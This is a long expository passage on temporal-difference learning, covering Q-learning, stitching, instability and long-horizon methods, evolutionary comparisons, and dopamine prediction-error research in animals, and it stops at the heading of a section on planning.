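The critic in an actor-critic method can learn its values from experience in two main ways. A *Monte Carlo* method waits until the episode ends, then moves each estimate towards the return that followed. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* waits only one step, then moves the estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. With TD learning, the estimates used to train the policy are therefore learned largely from other estimates.

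Richard Sutton developed TD methods in the 1980s. Barto traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and says that the learning signal resembles the activity of dopamine neurons.

### Learning one estimate from another

The simplest version, TD(0), makes this change after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the TD error. The previous section used it to score the policy's actions, and here it is used to correct the critic. A Monte Carlo method uses the same rule but replaces $r + \gamma V(s')$ with the return $G$. Researchers call the TD version *bootstrapping* because its target includes an estimate from the same value function. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), describes it as learning "a guess from a guess".

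The chapter's example is a driver predicting how long the trip home will take. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, revises the estimate along the way, gets stuck behind a truck and arrives after 43 minutes. The values are the undiscounted minutes remaining, and each error is the target minus the prediction.

| Stage | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | Monte Carlo error | TD error |
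|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| At the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 10 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Monte Carlo and TD change the prediction made at the car in opposite directions. The prediction was 35 minutes and the rest of the trip took 38, so Monte Carlo raises it. TD lowers it towards 30, because the highway took only 15 minutes and the driver then expected 15 more. The truck caused a delay later in the trip, and TD uses that delay to correct the predictions made closer to it. If the truck was bad luck, the TD update is better for predicting future drives in the rain.

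As in generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 1$, the TD errors from each stage onward add up to the Monte Carlo error. For the prediction made at the office, the sum is $10 - 5 + 5 + 3 + 0 = 13$. The two are exactly equal as long as the estimates stay fixed during the trip. This identity also explains why TD learning has trouble with very long tasks.

For a fixed policy and a table with a separate value for each state, TD(0) converges to the correct values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. As of the 2018 edition, nobody had proved that it converges faster than Monte Carlo, but it usually does on tasks that involve chance. The chapter compares the two on a random walk over five states, where leaving at the right end gives a reward of 1 and leaving at the left end gives 0. Averaged over 100 runs, TD's error was consistently lower.

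### What eight episodes say about a state seen once

In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto, the task is to estimate the values of two states, A and B, from eight recorded episodes. One episode started in A, moved to B with no reward, and ended with no reward. The other seven started in B and ended immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with no reward.

B occurred eight times and was followed by a reward of 1 six times, so Monte Carlo and TD(0) both give it a value of 3/4. A occurred once, and the return that followed was 0, so Monte Carlo gives it a value of 0. TD(0), applied repeatedly to the same eight episodes until the values settle, gives A the value $0 + V(B) = 3/4$.

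The Monte Carlo answer of 0 fits the record perfectly, since the only visit to A returned 0. TD's answer of 3/4 would be correct if the world worked exactly as the record suggests, with A always leading to B and B yielding a reward of 1 three times in four. If what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there, which is called the *Markov property*, 3/4 should predict new episodes better because it is based on eight visits to B, while the 0 is based on a single visit to A.

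That condition can fail. Suppose A is arriving late at a shop and B is standing at the counter. Late customers find the shelves empty, so the failure after A was not due to chance, and 0 may be closer to A's true value. Because the description of B leaves out the time of day, TD estimates the late customers' success from the average for all customers.

All eight outcomes in the TD estimate are real, but seven come from episodes that never visited A. This breaks the requirement that variants gain or lose by their own real outcomes, though more mildly than the overvalued state in the previous section did, because none of the outcomes is imaginary. Pure selection would judge A by its single failure until the agent tried it again.

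### Q-learning and routes that nobody took

TD(0) evaluates the behaviour that produced the data. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values of the best possible behaviour:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Q-learning changes the target to use the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state, whichever action the agent took there. It can therefore learn from data that another policy collected, which makes it an *off-policy* method. With a table of values, its estimates converge to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably.

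Suppose an agent has two recorded episodes. In one it walks from home to a crossroads, turns left and ends in a swamp with no reward. In the other it walks from a mill to the same crossroads, turns right and reaches a market, which gives a reward of 1. It also knows that staying at home gives a reward of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and repeated passes over the record, Q-learning values the left turn at 0 and the right turn at 1. It values leaving home at $0 + 0.9 \times \max(0, 1) = 0.9$, which is more than the 0.5 for staying. An agent that follows these values leaves home, turns right at the crossroads and reaches the market, although no episode contains that route.

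Reinforcement learning researchers call this *stitching*. The real return from leaving home was 0, so a Monte Carlo learner would stay home. A TD(0) learner would also stay, because it averages the two turns and so values the crossroads at 0.5 and leaving home at 0.45. Taking the maximum changes the result because it discards the bad turn.

Stitching breaks the first condition of pure selection, that only tried variants gain, if whole sequences rather than single steps count as variants. The agent had tried each step, but it had never tried the sequence it came to prefer. On this reading the third condition also fails, because the new route arose through its predicted merit.

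In cliff walking, another of the chapter's examples, Q-learning favours a path that earns less reward during training. An agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and explores by making a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which follows the edge, so a random move occasionally takes the agent over it. *Sarsa*, a TD method whose target uses the action that the agent actually takes next, learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Selection on real outcomes would also favour the longer path for as long as the random moves continued, because Q-learning's values are correct only for an agent that has stopped making them.

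Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, give a rough measure of how much stitching improves performance. Their system learns to reach goals from a fixed record of behaviour. It uses one training objective for distances along recorded routes and another for stitching, which joins segments of different routes. Removing the second objective cut the average success rate on ten kinds of simulated task from 68 to 45 per cent. That objective also trains the system on distant goals, which may account for some of the loss.

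### Recombination joins histories without valuing them

Sexual reproduction also combines parts of different histories. When chromosomes from two parents exchange segments, an offspring can carry a favourable gene variant from each, in a combination no ancestor had.

Suppose one parental chromosome has a good variant followed by a poor one, and the other has the reverse. A crossover between the two positions produces good-good and poor-poor chromosomes equally often, and selection sorts them only after their carriers have lived, whereas Q-learning's maximum produces only the good-good combination.

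Failure also has different consequences in selection and Q-learning. If the walk from home to the swamp were an organism that left no offspring, both halves of it would be lost. Q-learning keeps the first half, from home to the crossroads, and raises its value because a different episode went well from there.

A defender of the selection view has a partial answer. If two gene variants at separate positions each become more common, the expected frequency of the pair rises in a large, well-mixed population even before any individual carries both. Westerdale's strings of transitions behave in much the same way: a string's share can grow because its parts have become more frequent. This explains how an untried combination can become more frequent, but not how a part that has so far only failed can receive credit.

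### Reproductive value

Biology does have a true value function. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how much an individual of a given age contributes, on average, to future generations. For a population of constant size, counting only females, this *reproductive value* satisfies

$$v_x = m_x + s_x\, v_{x+1}$$

where $m_x$ is the number of daughters a female has at age $x$ and $s_x$ is her chance of surviving to the next age. The unit is the value of one newborn. TD(0) moves its estimates towards a relation of the same form, with rewards in place of births and the discount factor in place of survival.

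In a hypothetical bird species, each one-year-old female has one daughter. Half of these females survive to age two, when they have six more daughters and die. A two-year-old is worth 6 newborns, and a one-year-old is worth $1 + 0.5 \times 6 = 4$. If a quarter of newborns reach age one, a newborn is worth $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, as it should be, since values are measured in newborns.

Fisher computed such values from tables of births and deaths. The population stores no such number, and selection works only through births and deaths. If a new predator halves the survival of one-year-old birds, the biologist's figure of 4 becomes wrong, but selection follows the new death rate immediately. A TD learner would keep reinforcing behaviour according to its old values until enough updates had corrected them. Animals may have evolved to act as though they weighed reproductive value, for example by defending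 older chicks harder than younger ones, but that tendency would be a product of past births and deaths.

Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert bring prediction into the selection view deliberately. Their starting point, in *The Formal Foundation of an Evolutionary Theory of Reinforcement* (2021), is that an animal's behaviour changes within its lifetime, long before anyone could count its descendants. Something else has to do the selecting, and they propose *statistical fitness predictors*: events, such as getting food, that go together with higher evolutionary fitness. From the Price equation they derive

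$$\Delta \bar b = \beta_{wp}\,\mathrm{Cov}(b, p) + \delta$$

Here $b$ is the amount of a behaviour, $p$ is the amount of the predictor, $\beta_{wp}$ is the slope of fitness on the predictor, and $\delta$ is the change from other causes. Suppose a bird spends 10, 20 and 30 minutes at a feeder on three days and gets 1, 2 and 3 grams of food. The covariance between time and food is 6.7. If each extra gram is associated with 0.03 more relative fitness, the average time at the feeder rises by 0.2 minutes.

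This weakens the contrast between selection and evaluation, because on this account reinforcement has always worked through a forecast of fitness. But the bird gets the food, and the link between food and fitness formed over many generations. In TD learning, a state with no food in it can reinforce behaviour because of predictions the animal or program made a moment ago. The account can formally be extended to learned predictors, since the equation does not specify where $p$ comes from. It would then also cover wrong predictors, which could let behaviour spread while fitness fell.

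### When estimates run away

TD learning can move its estimates further from the true values with every update. Suppose the estimated values of two states depend on a single adjustable number $w$, with the first state valued at $w$ and the second at $2w$. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and there is no reward, so both true values are 0. Suppose also that the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is $0.99 \times 2w - w = 0.98w$, so a step size of 0.1 multiplies $w$ by 1.098 at each update. If $w$ starts at 1, it is above 100 after 50 updates.

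Three ingredients produce this growth:

- *Bootstrapping*: the target contains $w$. With real returns the target would be 0, and $w$ would shrink.
- *Function approximation*: the two values share a parameter, so raising the first also raises the second. In a table, the first value would move to 0.99 times the second and stop.
- *Off-policy data*: the record shows the first step more often than the behaviour under evaluation would. If each episode also included the final step, that update would multiply $w$ by 0.6 and outweigh the growth.

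This combination is known as the *deadly triad*, and Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) cite it in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* as the common explanation for the instability of Q-learning with neural networks. Most deep Q-learning systems have all three ingredients. Computing targets with a slowly changing copy of the network, as TD3 does, makes training steadier, but $w$ would still diverge in the example. If the copy stays fixed while $w$ converges to its target, $w$ settles at 1.98 times the copy's value, and the next copy starts from there.

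### The debate about long tasks

Even when training is stable, small errors can add up over a long task. Seohong Park, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that current forms of Q-learning do not work on problems that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions, however much data and computing power they get. Park notes that the famous successes in board games and language-model training used other methods. The post also explains that a solution would matter because methods like REINFORCE need fresh data from the current policy, and collecting as many samples with a real robot as language-model training uses would take months.

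*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments behind this claim. The experiments used four very hard simulated tasks, in which a robot arm moves cubes or solves a button puzzle, or a humanoid crosses a giant maze. Each task had up to a billion recorded steps of varied behaviour, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the largest set of cubes. A network 35 times larger did not fix this.

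That result alone does not show that TD learning is at fault, because two of the four methods failed on the cubes without using it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks are also hard for the policy, which has to connect distant goals with immediate actions. To study the critic separately from the policy, they used a *combination lock*, a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained one Q-learner with one-step targets and another with targets that include 64 real rewards before the forecast. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values.

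Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive the reason from the same sum as in the driving example. In a task without chance or discounting, the error in a state's value equals the sum of all the later TD errors. If a typical TD error is 0.1 and the errors are independent, the total is about 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 10,000. If the errors all have the same sign, the totals are 10 and 1,000. A training curve that tracks only the TD error will look equally good in every case. In their tests on the lock, the one-step learner's error grew roughly a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. The sum of independent errors of constant size would have grown less than threefold, so simple accumulation cannot explain all of the growth.

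Including more real rewards shortens the chain of forecasts, but it also undoes stitching. The two-step return for leaving home in the earlier example is 0, because it includes the left turn into the swamp. With longer targets, an action's estimated value depends partly on whatever mistakes came after it in the record. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that learning from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even in simple environments and with unlimited data.

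The 2026 methods are designed to use real outcomes only where they help. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. At the crossroads, this rule would extend the target through the right turn but stop it before the left one. On six groups of simulated tasks, their method averaged a 74 per cent success rate, compared with 49 per cent for the best ordinary TD method. The same long targets performed worst when used without the rule. With the rule, however, 77 per cent of the targets were still ordinary one-step forecasts, and none used more than six of the 16 available steps. The method's weakness is that the critic's own ratings determine which outcomes can correct it.

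Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and add penalties for value estimates that are inconsistent over longer stretches. A penalty raises the estimate at the start of a recorded stretch if the rewards that followed, plus the estimated value of the state where the stretch ended, add up to more than that estimate. A bad stretch does not lower the estimate in this way, because the best policy could have avoided it. The method beat both one-step and multi-step TD in their tests, and reached 62 per cent in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

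A third approach changes the order of the updates. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, work on tasks where the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, so that the route from start to goal can be no longer than the route through any midpoint. The value of a long route then comes from the values of its two halves. In the best case, a route of 1,000 steps needs about ten such doublings, compared with 1,000 one-step updates. Jeon and Lee's system makes the halving systematic and always trains the short segments first. They compared it with earlier methods on the five hardest long tasks of a standard benchmark:

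| Method | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| One-step TD | 11 |
| Monte Carlo | 33 |
| Transitive RL | 45 |
| Multi-step TD | 49 |
| SHARSA, a two-level method from Park, Frans and colleagues | 55 |
| Jeon and Lee's system | 64 |

Learning from real outcomes alone did three times as well here as learning from one-step forecasts alone, and mixtures of the two did better than either. The advantage of bootstrapping over selection-like learning therefore depends on the length of the task. The top result assumes an environment without chance, and SHARSA was ahead on the two cube tasks, by 74 to 37 per cent and by 15 to 5 per cent. Park's diagnosis has held up well so far, since the methods that improved on one-step TD all add some link across longer stretches of time. The claim that Q-learning does not scale looks weaker than it did in mid-2025, although no method has yet mastered the hardest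 tasks.

### Temporal-difference learning and evolutionary search

An *evolutionary algorithm* avoids the problem of accumulating forecasts because it makes no forecasts. It keeps a population of policies, scores each by the total reward it collects, and breeds the next generation from the best ones, with random changes. Comparing it with a method that uses value functions can therefore directly test what value functions add.

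John Holland combined the two approaches early on. His *classifier systems* are sets of simple rules that share credit through the bucket brigade. If each rule passes back a fraction $c$ of its value, called its strength, and any reward goes to the rule then in charge, a rule's strength changes as

$$S \leftarrow S + c\,(S' - S) + r$$

where $S'$ is the strength of the next rule. Apart from discounting and the scale of the reward, this is the TD(0) update. Suppose three rules act in sequence, all start at zero, the last earns 10 and $c = 0.1$. After the first trial only the last rule has any strength. It pays 1 to the middle rule on the second trial, and the middle rule pays 0.1 to the first on the third. Meanwhile a genetic algorithm copies and recombines the strongest rules. Holland's system thus has a real population with reproduction and variation, but fitness within it is a learned forecast.

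Whiteson, Taylor and Stone (2007), in *Empirical Studies in Action Selection with Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the first careful comparisons of TD and evolutionary methods. They tested Sarsa, a TD method, against NEAT, which evolves both the connections and the weights of neural networks. In their game, Keepaway, three simulated footballers try to keep the ball from two opponents, and the player with the ball chooses between holding it and passing to either teammate. NEAT had a population of 100 networks and needed about 60 games to score each one reliably, or 6,000 games per generation. At around ten seconds a game, each generation took about 17 hours of simulated play.

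Sarsa learned much faster, but NEAT ended with better policies, and the difference was statistically significant after 650 simulated hours. When Whiteson and colleagues removed the noise from the players' sensors, Sarsa learned faster and had better policies throughout. This fits the eight-episode example. With noisy sensors, situations that look the same can have different prospects, and TD spreads value between them. NEAT evaluates a whole policy by its results, so it needs no assumption about states. The comparison covers 20 runs of Sarsa and only five of NEAT, in one game, and Whiteson and colleagues warn that no such comparison can be conclusive.

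They also built a hybrid, NEAT+Q, in which evolution designs the networks and Q-learning trains them during their lifetimes. On a car-control problem and a server-scheduling problem it could outperform both NEAT alone and Q-learning with hand-designed representations. Selection there favours networks that learn well from forecasts, which is closer to the position of an animal species than either method is by itself. (Some trained networks go further and carry out TD-like computations in their activity, without any change of weights.)

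Interest in the contest revived when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI published *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method tries many random variations of a network's weights and moves the weights towards the variations that earned more reward. They compared it with A3C, a leading actor-critic method of the time, on 51 Atari games, and it did better on 23 and worse on 28. It needed three to ten times as much data, but its trials can run in parallel on many machines, so it finished in an hour while A3C took a day. Salimans and colleagues also say it tolerates very long tasks and delayed rewards, because it has no value function in which errors could build up.

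Shauharda Khadka and Kagan Tumer then combined the two methods in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their population of policies evolves by total reward, and its experience also trains a separate actor-critic learner. The system periodically copies that learner's policy into the population, where it competes on real returns like any other member. These copied policies are far from blind variants, because the critic guided their training, but whether they stay still depends on selection by outcomes.

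## Reward prediction errors in animal learning

In the simplest version of selection by consequences, a reward strengthens whatever came just before it. Skinner argued for this in 1948, after experiments in which food arrived regardless of what the animal did. Responses that happened to come just before the food still became more frequent. *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event* (Donahoe, 2014) quotes Skinner's conclusion that calling a reward contingent on a response may mean "nothing more than that it follows the response". Twenty years later, experiments showed that an animal can learn nothing about an event even when it comes just before a reward or punishment many times.

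### Blocking

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to press a lever for food, then sometimes turned on a noise, a light or both, followed by a mild electric shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the presses made during a cue by the total made during the cue and an equally long period before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the rat ignored the cue, and 0 means it stopped pressing. The table gives the ratios when the light came on alone.

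| Training before the test | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials with noise, then 8 with both | 0.45 |
| 24 trials with noise only | 0.44 |
| 8 trials with both, then 16 with noise | 0.25 |

In the first two groups, shock followed the light eight times. Rats with no earlier training were very afraid of the light, while those that had already learned about the noise reacted to the light almost as if it had never preceded a shock. Kamin called this *blocking*. Donahoe notes that other researchers soon found blocking in operant learning too, so it is not limited to fear or to Pavlov's procedure.

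In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains it:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V)$$

Here $V$ is the strength of one cue, $\sum V$ is the combined strength of all the cues present, and $\lambda$ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support. If the noise already has a strength of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the difference $\lambda - \sum V$ is zero and the light gains nothing. If both cues start at zero, they share the gain and end at 0.5 each. A larger outcome raises $\lambda$, so it should restore learning about the light. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that experiments have confirmed this.

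Blocking disproves Skinner's 1948 formula but fits the comparison with evolution well. In the replicator equation, a variant spreads only if its fitness is above the population's mean, and in blocking, a reward strengthens a cue only if the reward is better than predicted. Genetics has a parallel for the difference between Kamin's first two groups. While a beneficial gene variant is spreading, a neutral variant next to it on the chromosome spreads too, because offspring inherit them together. Once every member of the population has the beneficial variant, its carriers have only average fitness, so being next to it no longer helps a neutral variant spread.

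The noise might block learning about the light by competing for the rat's attention, so blocking does not by itself prove that a prediction is responsible. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, point to their earlier work on crickets, which removed the competing cue. They paired an odour with water while a drug interfered with octopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning in insects. The crickets did not learn to respond to the odour, either during this training or when it continued without the drug. The prediction-error explanation is that the drug had stopped the crickets from learning to respond but not from learning to predict the water, so the water was no longer unexpected.

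### Reinforcement by a cue with no reward

One of Pavlov's assistants taught a dog that the sound of a metronome meant food, then showed it a black square just before the metronome sounded, without giving food. After ten such pairings, the dog salivated at the square. Psychologists call this *second-order conditioning*. In the 1930s, Skinner found something similar for actions. He taught rats that the click of a food dispenser meant food, and they then learned to press a lever that produced only the click, although they eventually stopped.

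The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite for the dog. When the square and metronome are present without food, their combined strength is too high, so both should lose strength. TD learning predicts the dog's result because it updates its estimates within a trial. Suppose the metronome has a value of 1, the square has a value of 0, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting. When the metronome starts, the error is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so the square's value rises to 0.1. The metronome then loses a tenth of its value because no food follows. Over repeated pairings, the square's value peaks at 0.39 after nine or ten and falls to 0.14 after thirty.

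Natural selection has no equivalent to learning from a prediction, because an organism gains no descendants by producing something that usually precedes them. The square gains its effect because the animal still expects food after the metronome, even though food no longer follows it. Without food, both the square and Skinner's click eventually lose their effect, but the animal's behaviour changes in the meantime.

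### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release widely across the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of these neurons in macaques with the TD error. In some of the recordings, a monkey received juice for pressing a lever after a small light came on. The comparison below assumes the juice is worth 1.

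| Event | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | +1 | Fire more |
| Light that predicts juice | +1 | Fire more |
| Juice that the light predicted | 0 | No change |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | −1 | Fire less |

According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80 per cent of recorded neurons behaved this way. The responses last one or two tenths of a second (*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*). *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) shows that in TD simulations the error occurs at the reward early in training, then moves back step by step to the events that predict it.

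Recordings cannot show that these signals cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do with a blocking experiment in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. Their rats learned that a sound meant sugar water, then heard the sound together with a new visual cue before the same sugar water. Normally the sound would block learning about the visual cue. But the researchers had made the rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and used a laser to activate them as the sugar water arrived. When the visual cue later appeared alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than rats whose neurons had been activated at other times.

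The sugar water was no better than before, so the added learning came from the stimulation. Rats will work for this kind of stimulation, so it may have acted as an extra reward. The result would then be ordinary unblocking by a larger outcome. Steinberg and colleagues instead interpret the stimulation as an artificial prediction error.

A later experiment bears more directly on reinforcement without reward. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, briefly silenced rats' dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that already predicted food. This prevented second-order conditioning, in which rats learn about a new cue that comes before the old one. It did not disrupt blocking, in which rats learn little about a cue added to one that already predicts the food. If the burst of dopamine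 had been the prediction itself, silencing it would have made the food surprising again, and the rats would have learned about the added cue. The burst therefore seems to act as an error signal, and it can strengthen responses to an earlier cue when no reward arrives.

### The unified reinforcement principle

The behaviour analysts John Donahoe, José Burgos and David Palmer had offered a selectionist answer to the problem of blocking in *A Selectionist Approach to Reinforcement* (1993). Their *unified reinforcement principle* adds to selection by consequences the condition that an event reinforces only if it changes what the animal is doing. Food makes a hungry dog salivate, but if a metronome has already made the dog salivate, food changes little and so reinforces little. Donahoe uses this principle to explain blocking without mentioning expectations.

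In support, Donahoe describes an experiment he ran with Rosemarie Vegas on swallowing, a response that starts a few hundred milliseconds after liquid enters the mouth and lasts for seconds. This delay let them vary a cue's timing relative to both the liquid and the swallowing. Animals learned about the cue whenever it came before or during the swallowing, regardless of its timing relative to the liquid. The result supports a role for the response in learning, but it does not show that learning depends on a *change* in response.

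The principle also covers second-order conditioning. The metronome makes the dog salivate and the square at first does not, so the start of the metronome is a change in behaviour and should strengthen the response to the square. Donahoe suggests that natural selection built the mechanism for events like food, and that learned cues could then exploit it. In the 1993 neural-network model the reinforcing signal is

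$$d_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

where $a_t$ is the activity at time $t$ of a unit that stands for the dopamine neurons. Food activates this unit directly, and cues can learn to activate it. If $a$ is read as the reward or predicted reward at each moment, this is essentially a TD error without discounting. The principle therefore explains second-order conditioning in the same way as TD learning does, by letting a learned reaction count as a consequence. It is still selection in a broad sense, but no longer by real outcomes.

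The cricket experiment is harder to explain. The drugged crickets had not learned to respond to the odour, so when training resumed, water should still have changed their behaviour and they should have learned. Donahoe could reply that the relevant change is in the brain, since he accepts that learning can occur when drugs have paralysed an animal's muscles. But his principle would then be hard to distinguish from a neural prediction error. Animals can also learn to connect two neutral events, such as a tone and a light, when neither provokes much of a response.

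Burgos has since abandoned the selectionist framework. In *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism* (2018), he explains that he pursued selection by reinforcement for about a decade before deciding that it had the same flaws as Skinner's thesis. He still works on the 1993 model but says it never needed the selectionist framework.

De Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, offer a different selectionist account, based on Borgstede and Eggert's fitness predictors. They compare blocking to a statistical regression with two predictors that overlap: the light adds no information about the outcome beyond what the noise already provides, so behaviour does not change in response to it. This predicts the main result, but a regression over all the trials ignores their order. Kamin's second and fourth groups had the same 24 trials in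 opposite orders, and their ratios were 0.45 and 0.25. (The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict 0.25 either, because the later noise-only trials should leave the light's strength unchanged.)

In their account, a learned reinforcer is a link in the statistical relationship between behaviour and fitness. Suppose Pavlov's dog had 20 trials with the metronome and food, then 10 with the square and metronome but no food. The square and food never occurred together, so their covariance cannot be positive. Across the 30 trials, it is $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.22$. To explain why the dog salivates at the square, they have to combine the relationship between the square and metronome with the earlier one between the metronome and food, which again means that one forecast is learned from another.

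Selectionists also resist talk of prediction because it seems to attribute foresight to the animal. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, argues that reinforcement, like natural selection, can produce behaviour that looks purposeful without any foresight. This is compatible with TD learning, where a prediction may be only the strength of a connection. But a stored value can affect learning before any outcome arrives, whether or not the animal consciously expects anything.

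### Looking back from rewards

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) posed the strongest challenge to the TD account of dopamine. In the paper's theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that precede rewards more often than chance. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and 10 rewards arrive, each just after a tone. The animal can learn the probability that a tone preceded a reward, which is 1, and multiply it by the ratio of rewards to tones to get the probability that a tone leads to a reward, $1 \times 10/100 = 0.1$.

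Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that many classic dopamine results fit both theories, so they designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. Under TD learning, the dopamine response to each drop should stay about the same or shrink as the mice get used to the rewards. Under the backward-looking theory, the response should grow, and it did. They concluded from the full set of tests that dopamine conveys learned causes of reward rather than TD errors.

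Second-order conditioning doesn't require a reward in this theory either. Dopamine signals whether an event has become meaningful enough to learn about, and a learned cue can meet that criterion and trigger a search for its own causes. The theory looks closer to selection by consequences when the event is a real reward, which triggers a search for what produced it. The correction for chance also resembles the subtraction of mean fitness, since a cue that is always present gets no credit.

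The same laboratory also questioned whether learning depends on the number of rewarded trials. In *Few-shot learning* (2023), Burke, Jeong and colleagues gave one group of mice a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward as another over the same total time. The two groups learned about equally well, so each pairing in the sparse schedule produced about ten times as much learning. This contradicts any theory in which every reward adds a fixed amount of strength, but it is compatible with selection in general, which does not specify the size of each update.

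*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) defends TD learning against the backward-looking theory. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed. The backward-looking theory predicts a decline in both cases, because the original odour came before a smaller share of all rewards. TD learning explains the difference if rewards without warning raise the value of the waiting period between trials. If that value rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the odour is worth 1, the error when the odour appears falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This explanation has a weakness, because it depends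 on how the modeller divides the waiting period into states, although neural networks trained with TD learning developed similar states on their own.

Researchers have made similar adjustments to reconcile TD learning with other results. Dopamine in part of the brain climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be zero. Dudhabhate and Costa note that TD learning can explain this if the animal's value estimates rise more and more steeply near the goal. Without discounting, for example, successive estimates of 1, 4, 9 and 16 give errors of 3, 5 and 7. Others think the signal reflects value or motivation. In either case the signal contains a learned evaluation, so rejecting the TD explanation here would not be a reason to return to simple selection.

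### Value-free signals

Some dopamine neurons behave differently from those in the 1997 recordings. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region involved in learning actions, signalled how unexpected the mouse's movement was, given the sound. This signal, which they call an *action prediction error*, strengthens the connection between a sound and whatever action the mouse takes, whether or not the action is rewarded.

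A simple version moves the strength of a habit towards 1 when the mouse performs the action and towards 0 when it does something else. With a step size of 0.1, a left-turn habit of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a left turn and falls to 0.45 after a right turn. If the mouse turns left half the time, the average change is zero, but chance can still move the habit to one extreme. This closely resembles *genetic drift*, the random change in the shares of equally fit variants. If rewards lead the mouse to turn left 80 per cent of the time, a habit of 0.5 gains 0.03 on average in the next trial and gradually strengthens.

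Greenstreet and colleagues found that action prediction errors could not support reward-guided learning alone, but could make it more stable when combined with reward prediction errors. Of the dopamine findings, this is the least troublesome for the selection view. In Campbell's terms, the value-free signal helps to retain behaviour that reward has already selected. But which behaviour is retained still depends on reward prediction errors, and therefore on learned values.

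*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned about cues, with and without rewards. The cues did not acquire value, but the rats learned to connect them with the events that followed, including events with no value. Steinberg and colleagues' result can be interpreted the same way, because a rat may go to the sugar port when a cue brings sugar to mind, even if the cue itself has no value for it.

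Because of such findings, Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to substantially revise or abandon the TD account of dopamine, although Costa is not a neutral judge, having published some of the evidence against it. One alternative they describe keeps the prediction errors but applies them to other features of events as well as value. Dopamine would then help an animal learn which events follow which. Such learning need not make any behaviour more common at the time, but the animal can use it later to choose an action it has never tried.

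## Planning with a model before acting

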